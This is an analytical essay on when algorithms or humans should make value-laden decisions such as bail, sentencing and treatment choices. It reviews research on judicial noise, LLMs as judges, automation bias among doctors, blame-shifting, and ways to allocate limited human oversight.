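A question about someone's values can include a prediction. When a patient near the end of life can no longer speak, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed studies that gave the same hypothetical treatment choices to patients and to the relatives or other surrogates who would decide for them. The surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. A more accurate algorithm would give patients more of what they value, and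 nobody would have to judge whether they were right to value it.

### Inconsistent values

Another argument for relying on algorithms is that people apply their own values inconsistently. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected much of the evidence in *Noise* (2021), a book about variation between judgments that ought to be the same. In one study they describe, 208 American federal judges set sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The judges all agreed in only 3 cases on whether to send the defendant to prison. The average sentence was 7 years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than 3.5 years on average.

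Researchers can measure noise, the variation between judges deciding the same case, without knowing the right sentence. This makes the measure especially useful for decisions that involve values. If one judge gives three years and another gives seven in the same case, they can't both be right unless the right sentence depends on which judge hears the case. Few people would accept that it does, and defendants don't choose their judges.

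Some of this variation may still be sincere disagreement. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein separate three kinds of noise. Some judges are harsher than others overall. Judges also differ in which offenses they treat most harshly, so one may punish fraud severely and another drug crimes. And the same judge may decide differently on another day. The first two kinds can reflect stable values that a judge would defend, though a court may reasonably want its judges to follow one policy.

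Nobody defends the third kind, in which irrelevant events affect decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost, with a larger effect among judges who had studied there. Some findings of this type are fragile. Ludwig and Mullainathan also cite evidence that immigration judges refuse more applicants on hot days, but Holger Spamann found no such effect after correcting and extending the data.

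### A formula that copies the judge

One way to remove day-to-day variation is to fit a formula to a person's past decisions and use it to decide new cases, as the New York bail study did with its simulated "predicted judge". The formula often does better than the person whose decisions it copies.

Lewis Goldberg showed in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) that a formula fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. Twenty-nine clinicians had used the results of a personality test to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Their judgments correlated 0.28 on average with the patients' actual diagnoses, while formulas that Goldberg fitted to each clinician's own judgments averaged 0.31. Robyn Dawes (1971) did the same for a university committee that admitted graduate students in psychology. The committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with professors' later ratings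 of the students, compared with 0.25 for the formula's ratings. These gains are small, but they came without any new information.

This method seems well suited to decisions about values, because the formula can be built from past decisions alone, without data on outcomes. A court could learn how much weight its judges usually give to youth or remorse, then apply those weights consistently. But we know Goldberg's formulas were better than the clinicians only because he could check both against diagnoses. Without a similar check, a researcher can show that the formula is more consistent than the judge, but has to argue separately that its decisions are better.

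In later work, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan gave formulas random weights, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against, and these predicted about as well as formulas fitted to people's judgments. The exact weights often matter little for prediction because the facts overlap, but in sentencing they are what people disagree about. Doubling the weight on youth might barely change how well a formula predicts reoffending, yet it would mean taking a different view of what young offenders deserve.

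### Where the comparison breaks down

The simplest objection to applying the evidence to decisions about values is that they may have no agreed outcome to score them against. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk assessment for their review because a later arrest or a missed court date is a fairly clear benchmark, whereas the correctness of a legal opinion or the right amount of damages is very hard to measure. Consistency can't replace a benchmark, because a more consistent method can still have a larger error. The average squared error of a set of decisions is the square of their bias (the average error) plus the square of their noise (the standard deviation). If judges' prison sentences vary around the right one with a standard deviation of 3 years, their average squared error is 9. A formula that always gives 4 years too many has no noise, but its average squared error is 16. Someone who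 doesn't know the right sentence can see that the formula is more consistent but can't tell that its error is larger.

A formula based on past decisions may also repeat the wrongs in them. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that discrimination explains about two-thirds of the gap in pretrial release rates between Black and white defendants. A model of those judges would discriminate more consistently than they do. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that people can diagnose and fix a biased formula more easily than a biased judge. That is a strong argument once people agree on what needs fixing. But in the Virginia data, leniency toward young defendants and harshness toward Black defendants are both patterns in who got an alternative to jail, so someone has to decide which pattern to keep.

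People may also work out what they value by deciding. A man of 80 with advanced cancer may have said for years that he wanted every possible treatment, then change his mind when a doctor describes what two more months of chemotherapy would be like. A formula built from his earlier statements would predict the old answer. Judges, too, may discover what they think a rule is for when they meet a case that the people who wrote it never imagined. But a patient may also change his mind because he is frightened, and feel differently the next day. Asking him again after a few days would help to show whether the change reflects what he values.

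Finally, the legitimacy of a decision may depend on who makes it. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that even if an AI could predict exactly how a good judge would decide a case, its prediction would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and would not supply the reasons that make a legal decision valid. One reply is that judges' written reasons may not be what led them to their decisions either. A defender of the argument can respond that the reasons have to justify the decision, and that a judge can endorse them and take responsibility for them whatever first prompted the choice.

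If a court used AI, someone would still have to choose the system. Some lawyers see a contract as a promise the parties must keep, while others see it as an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a language model is now a legal judgment between these views. A court administrator who chose a model for its price could change how judges treat broken contracts without anyone arguing for the change.

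### Language models as judges

Researchers have recently begun asking language models legal and moral questions. These experiments are easy to misread because they use different standards for a good answer, and some use none.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided an appeal in an invented war-crimes case. The original researchers varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic. Legally, only the first should matter. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and were unaffected by sympathy, as law students' decisions had been. The judges were swayed by sympathy and gave precedent little weight. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, but failed.

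Lawyers call the model's approach formalism. Realism is the view that judges also respond to policy, morality and their own preferences. GPT-4o did better than the judges by the formalist standard. But the judges' sympathy could be a payoff that this standard omits, if a good legal system needs people who will soften a rule when it produces a harsh result. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" after reminding the audience that students had decided like the AI.

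The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), weakens that defence of the judges. Participants had to decide which of two states' laws applied to a car accident. Some used Wyoming's rule, which always picks the state where the accident happened, and others used South Dakota's more flexible standard, which gives weight to where the parties live. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while judges gave it 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Sympathy didn't influence the judges here, so mercy can't explain their departures from the law. Posner and Saran caution that judges applying the flexible standard may have been using the discretion it gives them, but this can't explain departures from Wyoming's strict rule. Judges normally have clerks to research such technical points, so the experiment probably understates how well they do in court.

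*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on invented cases in which following a rule would be unjust. It collected about 50,000 decisions in six experiments and did not score them against a correct answer. People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do, but remained far more rigid than people. This is a reason to doubt that the models would weigh competing aims as people do, though it doesn't show how much weight justice should get.

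A fourth experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, compared models' sentences in two invented cases of rape and violence with those of 123 retired judges, and used the judges' average as the correct sentence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, but variation among repeated answers from a few models isn't the same as variation among 123 people. And if every judge was too harsh, a model that matched their average would also be too harsh but would still get a perfect score.

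Some legal scholars think it is too early to use models even for the narrower tasks. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) examine proposals to have models interpret contracts and statutes, and conclude that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They find the results behind those proposals brittle and question whether the methods measure legal meaning.

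### Language models on moral questions

A correct answer is even harder to establish in tests of moral judgment. In a 2025 experiment, Danica Dillion and colleagues showed Americans advice on moral dilemmas from GPT-4o and from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Their approval was the only standard, so the experiment is good evidence that people would accept such advice but much weaker evidence that the advice is right. A fluent writer can make a bad answer persuasive.

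*OMIT the Action* (2026) measured a more specific tendency, to prefer doing nothing even when a question is reworded. Its researchers selected 218 dilemmas on which a panel representing five moral philosophies disagreed, then put them to eight models. The models favoured inaction more often on these than on dilemmas chosen at random. Choosing the longest dilemmas didn't reliably increase the preference for inaction, and choosing those with the most kinds of harm increased it only slightly, so the disagreement itself seems to matter. The researchers call the tendency a bias, though many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and on that view some preference for inaction is correct. The experiment does establish that a model can consistently favour one side of a question on which serious moral theories disagree, and a hospital or court that adopted the model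 would adopt that preference too.

### Choosing a treatment

Medicine has better benchmarks, but they cover only part of the choice. In *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026), Andrew Parsons separates diagnosis, which sorts a patient into a category, from management, which means deciding what to do and in what order. He cites an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 got 78% of complex published cases right, but he thinks doctors are still better at weighing treatment options, where knowing the disease often doesn't determine the best plan. He and Rodman would leave treatment decisions to clinicians.

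The trials of treatment advice that this debate relies on mostly compare a treatment plan with what other doctors would do. In the trial of GPT-4 with 92 doctors, experts wrote the scoring scheme. In the study of 461 virtual visits, physicians gave the highest grade only to care that followed guidelines. Those standards are reasonable for prescribing an antibiotic or ordering a urine culture, where nearly every patient wants the same thing.

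Comparisons of accuracy work badly for decisions like that of a man with advanced cancer who is considering chemotherapy. Suppose it would give him an average of three more months, half of them in hospital. An algorithm may estimate both figures better than his doctor, and he should hear the better estimates. But it is for him to decide whether six weeks at home are worth six weeks on a ward, and his doctor has no special authority on that question. A panel of experts who marked "chemotherapy" as the right answer would be scoring his values against their own.

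### How far the evidence reaches

The existing research supports firmer conclusions about some decisions than about others, depending on how much of the decision somebody can score.

| Kind of decision | Example | What researchers can establish |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed aim | Whether a scan shows a tumour | Who is more accurate, and what a mandate costs |
| Several aims, with weights fixed in advance | Bail under a law that names the risks and sets a cut-off | The same, once they have estimated the outcomes nobody saw |
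| Several aims, with weights left open | A criminal sentence | Who forecasts better, and who applies their weights more evenly |
| The affected person's own aims | Chemotherapy near the end of life | Who forecasts better, and who better guesses what the person wants |
| Disputed aims and no outcome to check | Whether to enforce an unjust rule | Who is more consistent, and who agrees with a chosen group of people |

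Many decisions involve more than one kind of question. When a court decides whether a child should go home or stay with a foster family, the chance that a parent will hurt the child again is a forecast, and a judge who ignores a more accurate forecast puts the child at risk for no good reason. The court must also weigh that risk against the value of keeping brothers and sisters together. If the child is 15, the child's own wishes count as well. Evidence that an algorithm predicts abuse better than judges do supports relying on it for the forecast, but doesn't show how much risk to accept or how much the child's wishes should count.

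A legislature can also move a decision up the table by setting the weights itself. If Virginia's guidelines had included a higher cut-off for defendants under 23, researchers could have treated most departures from the recommendations as mistakes. The state would have kept much of the judges' mercy towards young defendants and seen the judges' bias more clearly. But a fixed cut-off treats a 22-year-old who planned a fraud like a 19-year-old whose friends talked her into stealing a car, unless whoever wrote it anticipated the difference.

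## Whether a required human decision preserves human agency

Someone who thinks a judge's mercy is worth some lost accuracy still has to show that requiring a human decision secures that mercy. The argument from human agency assumes that a person who is required to decide actually determines the outcome. But it is much easier for a law to require a person's signature than to make that person weigh the reasons and choose.

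### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole, makes a similar distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. A hospital director who signs every order the head pharmacist proposes has formal authority, but the pharmacist has most of the real authority. A mandate gives a person formal authority, but authorship also requires real authority, which depends on what the person does with the algorithm's advice.

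When an algorithm is more accurate, a person who often departs from it decides more but usually makes the decisions worse. Always following it avoids that loss of accuracy, but then the person decides very little.

For yes-or-no decisions, arithmetic limits how much anyone can decide against an algorithm without lowering accuracy. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in a share e of cases and the person overrides a larger share, q. They can correct at most e errors, and each remaining override turns a right answer into a wrong one. The change in accuracy is therefore at most

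e − (q − e) = 2e − q

Someone who overrides an algorithm more than twice as often as it makes errors must lower accuracy, even if they catch every error. They can override up to 20% of cases without lowering accuracy if the algorithm's error rate is 10%, but only 2% if it is 1%. In practice the limits are lower, because nobody catches every error.

Some official guidance does not account for this limit. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found that European and British data-protection authorities warn organisations that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. If a regulator expected people to disagree in 5% of cases and the algorithm was wrong in 1%, complying would reduce accuracy by at least 3 percentage points. It also wouldn't guarantee authorship, because a reviewer could change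 some outcomes by rejecting every twentieth recommendation to look independent, without weighing any of them.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can find out how much control a person has over a decision by changing the advice and seeing whether the decision changes too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

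| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 37 points |

If the two sets of images were about equally difficult, the last column shows the minimum share of images on which the suggestion determined whether the radiologist was right. For the inexperienced group, that was at least 6 images in 10, even though all the radiologists had full formal authority over every rating.

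Training in how to question AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, these doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

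The trial's result may reflect the effect of bad information rather than automation bias. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result will also diagnose less accurately, and nobody would call that a bias. The comparison group received sound advice and no group worked without AI, so the gap includes any benefit from that advice. A doctor who gave GPT-4o exactly as much weight as its usual accuracy deserved would still have done worse when it was wrong, so the trial can't show that the doctors trusted it too much.

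The objection matters less for the question of agency, because the recommendation influenced the diagnosis whether or not trusting it was reasonable. A defender of mandates could answer that a laboratory result also influences the diagnosis, yet the laboratory doesn't make the decision. But a laboratory result is one reason for the doctor to weigh, while a recommended diagnosis is a conclusion reached by weighing such reasons. A doctor who adopts it skips the weighing that authorship of the decision requires.

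Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors evidence that the AI was wrong. In their first experiment, 105 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Yet the doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the rest, and afterwards rated the drug as more effective for the first group.

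In the second experiment, the drug had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, so its correct rating on a scale of 0 to 100 was zero. The 118 doctors rated it 68 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 47 for the others. They treated 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, so a meaningless label changed the treatment rate by about 41 percentage points.

Following the labels also left the doctors with less evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, an average doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. The doctors could still compare recovery among treated patients in the two groups, but with about 27 in one and 17 in the other, chance alone would often produce a gap of 14 percentage points. A doctor who began by trusting the AI therefore had no overwhelming reason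 to stop, although chance can't explain why the doctors' ratings leaned towards the labels on average. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deference may have been reasonable, since the doctors had no other knowledge of the disease and nothing in the instructions suggested that the AI was untested. The belief that a useless drug worked may not have come from the AI, because people often make that mistake when most patients recover anyway.

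Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial published in 2026, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors evidently didn't copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the notes would also be similar if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have done anyway, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to a wrong assessment.

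Bail judges seem to have kept more control. In Dane County, seeing the risk tool's recommendation made the judge agree with it only about 6 percentage points more often. New York's judges rejected many of their tool's recommendations to release defendants. These judges exercise effective authority, so the concern in their case is the other half of the dilemma, that their overrides may do harm.

### Who gets the blame

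Advice can also influence a decision by changing the consequences for the decision-maker. Albright studied this in Kentucky, where a court officer describes each new case to a judge by telephone. In early 2011 the officer could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk score was low, moderate or high. A law that took effect that June added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. The scoring method stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

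Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Part of the rise might have come from the scores, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, the recommendation still increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Only about 16% of defendants near the cut-off would otherwise have received lenient bail, so the increase was 5 or 6 defendants in every hundred. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the scores.

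Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Albright says in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) that after the new law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The results fit this account better than the idea that recommendations only inform judges about risk, but they don't rule out other motives, such as respect for the new law or reluctance to give a reason for departing from it.

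Judges' behaviour before elections also suggests they think about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and how often defendants missed court or committed new crimes changed little. The judges may simply have wanted to look tough, but an algorithm's recommendation would have made detention easier to justify.

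In Kentucky, judges kept formal authority over each case, but some effective authority passed to the legislature, which had deliberately asked for more leniency than judges were showing. The law recommended leniency for every score below 14, while a recommendation matching judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. Someone who cares about the public's agency as well as the judge's can welcome this shift, but it would be harder to welcome if a software company had chosen the cut-off without any legislature considering it.

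Kentucky's judges could avoid blame by following the recommendation, but people who supervise machines often can't. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest person takes the blame when automation fails, even if they had little control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

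Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot stopped working and the pilots had to fly the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose, which stalled the plane. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme, and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. News reports focused on the pilots. American regulations likewise make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

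After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charging the safety driver. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the automatic braking built into the car. The safety driver had been looking down and shared the blame, but other people had made the decisions that left one person as the last safeguard.

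Elish doesn't claim that the human operator always takes the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The operators couldn't see the fault, and investigators had worked for months before the press reported it. Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is, and Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Still, requiring a human decision determines in advance whom to blame. If that person has no realistic chance to change the outcome, they become responsible for a decision they didn't really make.

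### When oversight makes a bad algorithm acceptable

A mandate can also affect whether an algorithm comes into use. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that these policies legitimize flawed systems. People are bad at catching an algorithm's mistakes, but the promise that somebody will catch them makes politicians and the public more willing to accept the algorithm.

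In the clearest example, a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk tool called COMPAS when sentencing. The court was worried about the tool's errors and biases, so it required that judges receive a list of warnings and keep their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence. If the score may change it, judges have to use their discretion to deal with the tool's errors and biases, and they have often used that discretion in harsh and racially biased ways.

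Oversight also lets an agency praise an algorithm and disown its mistakes. Austria's employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers get. It describes the system as objective and precise, but calls it a mere "second opinion" when people object. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after an incorrect facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives had only decided what to do with the matches from a system that the chief and the companies supplying it had chosen to use.

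Green shows that officials use human oversight to defend algorithms, but seldom shows that they would have rejected the algorithms without it. Loomis's case is the best evidence that they would have, because the court made discretion a condition of using the tool. Green's argument also applies mainly to bad algorithms. If an agency has tested a system thoroughly and found it more accurate than its staff, an oversight rule that helps the public accept the system may do some good. Green wants agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it, but doesn't conclude that algorithms should run unsupervised.

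### Agreeing after reflection

Defenders of mandates can reply that the rate at which people override an algorithm is a poor measure of how much they decide. A doctor who diagnoses a patient and then finds that the AI agrees has decided as fully as one who disagrees with it. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study of physicians who had tried an AI system, many said they preferred to complete their own assessment first and then use the AI's recommendation to question it. When they couldn't follow the AI's reasoning, they often went back to their own view.

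This is a good reply, but it has a checkable consequence. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, a doctor is right in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. If the doctor really judges first, the two will disagree in 26 cases out of 100. If the final decisions match the AI's in 98 cases, the doctor must have switched to the AI's answer in 24 of those 26. The doctor may have been persuaded by the AI's reasons, in which case the decision is still theirs. Or they may have switched because the AI is usually right. That is often sensible, but then their real choice was to trust the AI in general, and requiring a separate decision in every case adds little to it.

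Forming an independent view also takes effort, and people may stop making that effort if they expect the AI to be right. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an organisation that needs a person to work at finding out which choice is best. Giving that person the decision motivates them. The organisation also has a reason to spend less on making the AI reliable, and may even adopt a biased one. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that keeping people engaged can reduce accuracy even before anyone overrides the AI.

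### A power to refuse that people seldom use

Another reply is that the power to refuse matters even if people rarely use it. A nurse who can stop an infusion has control that a nurse who can only watch lacks, even if both let every infusion run. Designers may also take more care if they know somebody can reject their system's output. Because rare overrides can barely lower accuracy, protecting this kind of authority also reduces accuracy less than protecting any other kind.

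The power to intervene is little use, though, if the person can't recognise when to use it. The pilots of Flight 447 had full control for the last four minutes but couldn't make sense of what the plane was doing. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Elish also discusses, operators intervened and made things worse. An automatic system had correctly started the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so the operators wrongly concluded that there was too much of it and shut the pumps off.

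### Skilled people

Skilled people can have effective authority without reducing accuracy, because their overrides remove more errors than they create. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, a tenth of bail judges used that authority well enough to do better than the algorithm.

But a mandate gives the same authority to everyone in the job, including the other nine-tenths. Experience isn't a reliable way to identify the exceptions either. It didn't distinguish the better judges, and although the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions, they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with them. As algorithms improve, they also leave fewer errors for skilled people to correct.

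The dilemma is weaker where a decision depends on values. A judge in Virginia who spares a 19-year-old from jail despite a high risk score may have judged the risk correctly, so departing from the score need not make the decision less accurate by the judge's own standards. But an algorithm can influence such a decision even when the person making it rejects the algorithm's conclusion. Green cites experiments in which seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations in simulated bail and sentencing decisions.

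## Rules that keep human authority at a lower cost

Legislators can keep people in charge without giving a person the final say in every case. Where they place human authority determines whose agency the rule protects.

| Arrangement | Whose agency it mainly protects | Accuracy lost compared with the algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|
| People set the aims and cut-offs, and the algorithm decides each case | The public's | None by the stated aims, but nobody responds to unforeseen cases |
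| A person decides some cases and the algorithm the rest | The professional's, in some cases | None, if people are better at the cases they get |
| Only people with a good record of overrides have the final say | The skilled professional's | Little, after a trial period |
| The affected person chooses who decides, or can appeal | The affected person's | At most the share of cases in which people ask |
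| Oversight loosens as evidence accumulates | The professional's at first, then the regulator's | Whatever the early overrides cost, for a limited time |

People can set an algorithm's aims by saying how bad each kind of error is. If a legislature declares a missed cancer five times as bad as a needless recall, the software should recall every woman whose risk is above one in six. Voters can argue about how much worse a missed cancer is without understanding the software, and their answer then affects every case. The weakness is that a legislature can't foresee every case, such as that of a 19-year-old whose friends talked her into stealing a car. A judge could report that the rule treats her badly, and the legislature could then change it, but the change would come too late to help her.

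### Where to spend a limited number of human checks

The chest X-ray experiment favoured giving most images to either the AI or a radiologist, and seldom to both. A hospital that divides cases this way has to decide which ones to send to a radiologist. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) argues that choosing the cases where radiologists know most that the AI doesn't wastes checks, because a radiologist's opinion is useful only if it could change what the hospital does.

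Suppose the hospital considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm, so it recalls every patient whose risk is above one in six. The AI puts one patient's risk at 60%, and a radiologist's reading would move it to 40% or 80%. The hospital would recall the patient either way, so the reading is informative but doesn't reduce expected harm. The AI puts another patient's risk at 20%, and a reading is equally likely to move it to 10% or 30%. At 10%, the hospital would clear the patient instead. If one false alarm counts as one unit of harm, clearing this patient does 0.5 units of expected harm and recalling them does 0.9, so the reading saves 0.4 units half the time, or 0.2 on average.

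Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions. For each radiologist, they took the majority view of the other four as the right answer. When misses and false alarms counted as equally bad, the readings that most improved the AI's probabilities also tended to improve the decisions. That link disappeared for the same radiologists and images when a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a miss. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and AI disagreed most, about 97% of readings would have left the decision unchanged.

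When the errors were equally bad, choosing cases by the expected value of a check worked better than choosing those closest to the cut-off. Where few readings could change a decision, the two methods did about equally well, so checking cases near the cut-off is a sensible approach for a hospital. The study used a formula to combine the readings with the AI's estimates. The results might be worse if radiologists instead had the final say over the cases they checked.

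A reviewer also has to be able to fix the mistake. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and only a fifth could be checked. Choosing which to check by how likely they were to be wrong left 88% of the errors uncorrected. Also considering how fixable and serious the errors were reduced that to 72%. Both methods found almost the same number of errors, but the available evidence could correct about 102 of those found by the second method, compared with 43 for the first. No human reviewers took part, and the second method left more of the serious errors unchecked because they were harder to fix. The test also didn't count the benefit of stopping a wrong decision without correcting it, as when a doctor stops a dangerous treatment without knowing the right one.

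Any method that relies on the AI's own estimates will miss cases where the AI is confidently wrong. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) therefore recommends full human review of some randomly chosen cases, because an AI's errors tend to recur across cases. If a faulty update makes an AI wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who checks 100 random cases a month and recognises every error will almost certainly find an error in the first month. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the chance of finding one in the first month is 63%.

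An agency that audits several types of case must also divide its checks among them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, start from a classical rule that makes the number of checks proportional to the square root of

importance × remaining uncertainty / cost per check

A type of case that matters four times as much gets twice as many checks. The uncertainty is unknown at first, so the method estimates it as human answers come in. Compared with an equal split, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers in simulations, but only up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 questions. It estimates averages, which is closer to auditing an algorithm than to deciding individual cases. The small gain in the real survey suggests that an agency loses little by starting with an equal split.

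### Earning the final say

A tenth of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on the algorithm, and a judge's early record predicted their later one fairly well. A court could therefore give the final say only to judges whose past overrides have usually been right. Identifying those judges would take many cases. If the court required at least 60 correct overrides out of 100, a judge who overrides a fifth of cases would need 500 cases to complete the test, and one who overrides 2% would need 5,000.

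Even then, the skilled judge has only a 54% chance of passing, while a judge whose overrides are no better than a coin toss has a 3% chance. If a tenth of judges are skilled and the rest do no better than chance, about a third of those who pass will have passed by luck. These lucky judges would do no harm on average, though, and a harmful judge whose overrides are right only 40% of the time would almost never pass.

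Selective labels make it harder to score judges' objections to the algorithm, because nobody learns whether a judge was right to jail someone the algorithm would have released. For a while, a court could record these objections but release the people anyway, and their behaviour would show whether the objections were sound. To score objections to the algorithm's decisions to jail, the court would have to let judges release some of the people it would jail.

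### Letting the affected person choose

If patients can choose between an AI's diagnosis and a doctor's, only those who choose the doctor bear the extra risk of a wrong diagnosis. This protects patients' agency better than requiring a doctor's diagnosis for everyone, provided patients know how accurate each option is and can afford both.

Bail defendants shouldn't have the same choice, because other people bear part of the risk and almost every defendant would pick the more lenient option. Suppose an algorithm and a judge would each jail 30 of 100 defendants, but agree on only 20. If anyone the algorithm would jail can appeal to the judge, the court ends up jailing 20. Appeals to a human can catch mistakes like the false background check on Catherine Taylor, but a legislature that wants to keep jailing 30 of every 100 defendants would have to set the algorithm to jail more than 30 before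 appeals.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing oversight that loosens as evidence accumulates. Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been prescribing acne creams and gels to adults there. A patient answers questions and scans their face with a phone, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. It can't prescribe pills, and it must block or refer severe cases and pregnant patients, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

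The company described three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly. After that, doctors check only a sample, which Utah's office says will be at least 10% of prescriptions each month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes the sample as weekly.

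To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events, no missed "hard stops" (cases the AI should have refused) and the state's written approval. A severe adverse event would put every prescription back under a doctor's review. Patients can ask for a doctor at any time, free of charge.

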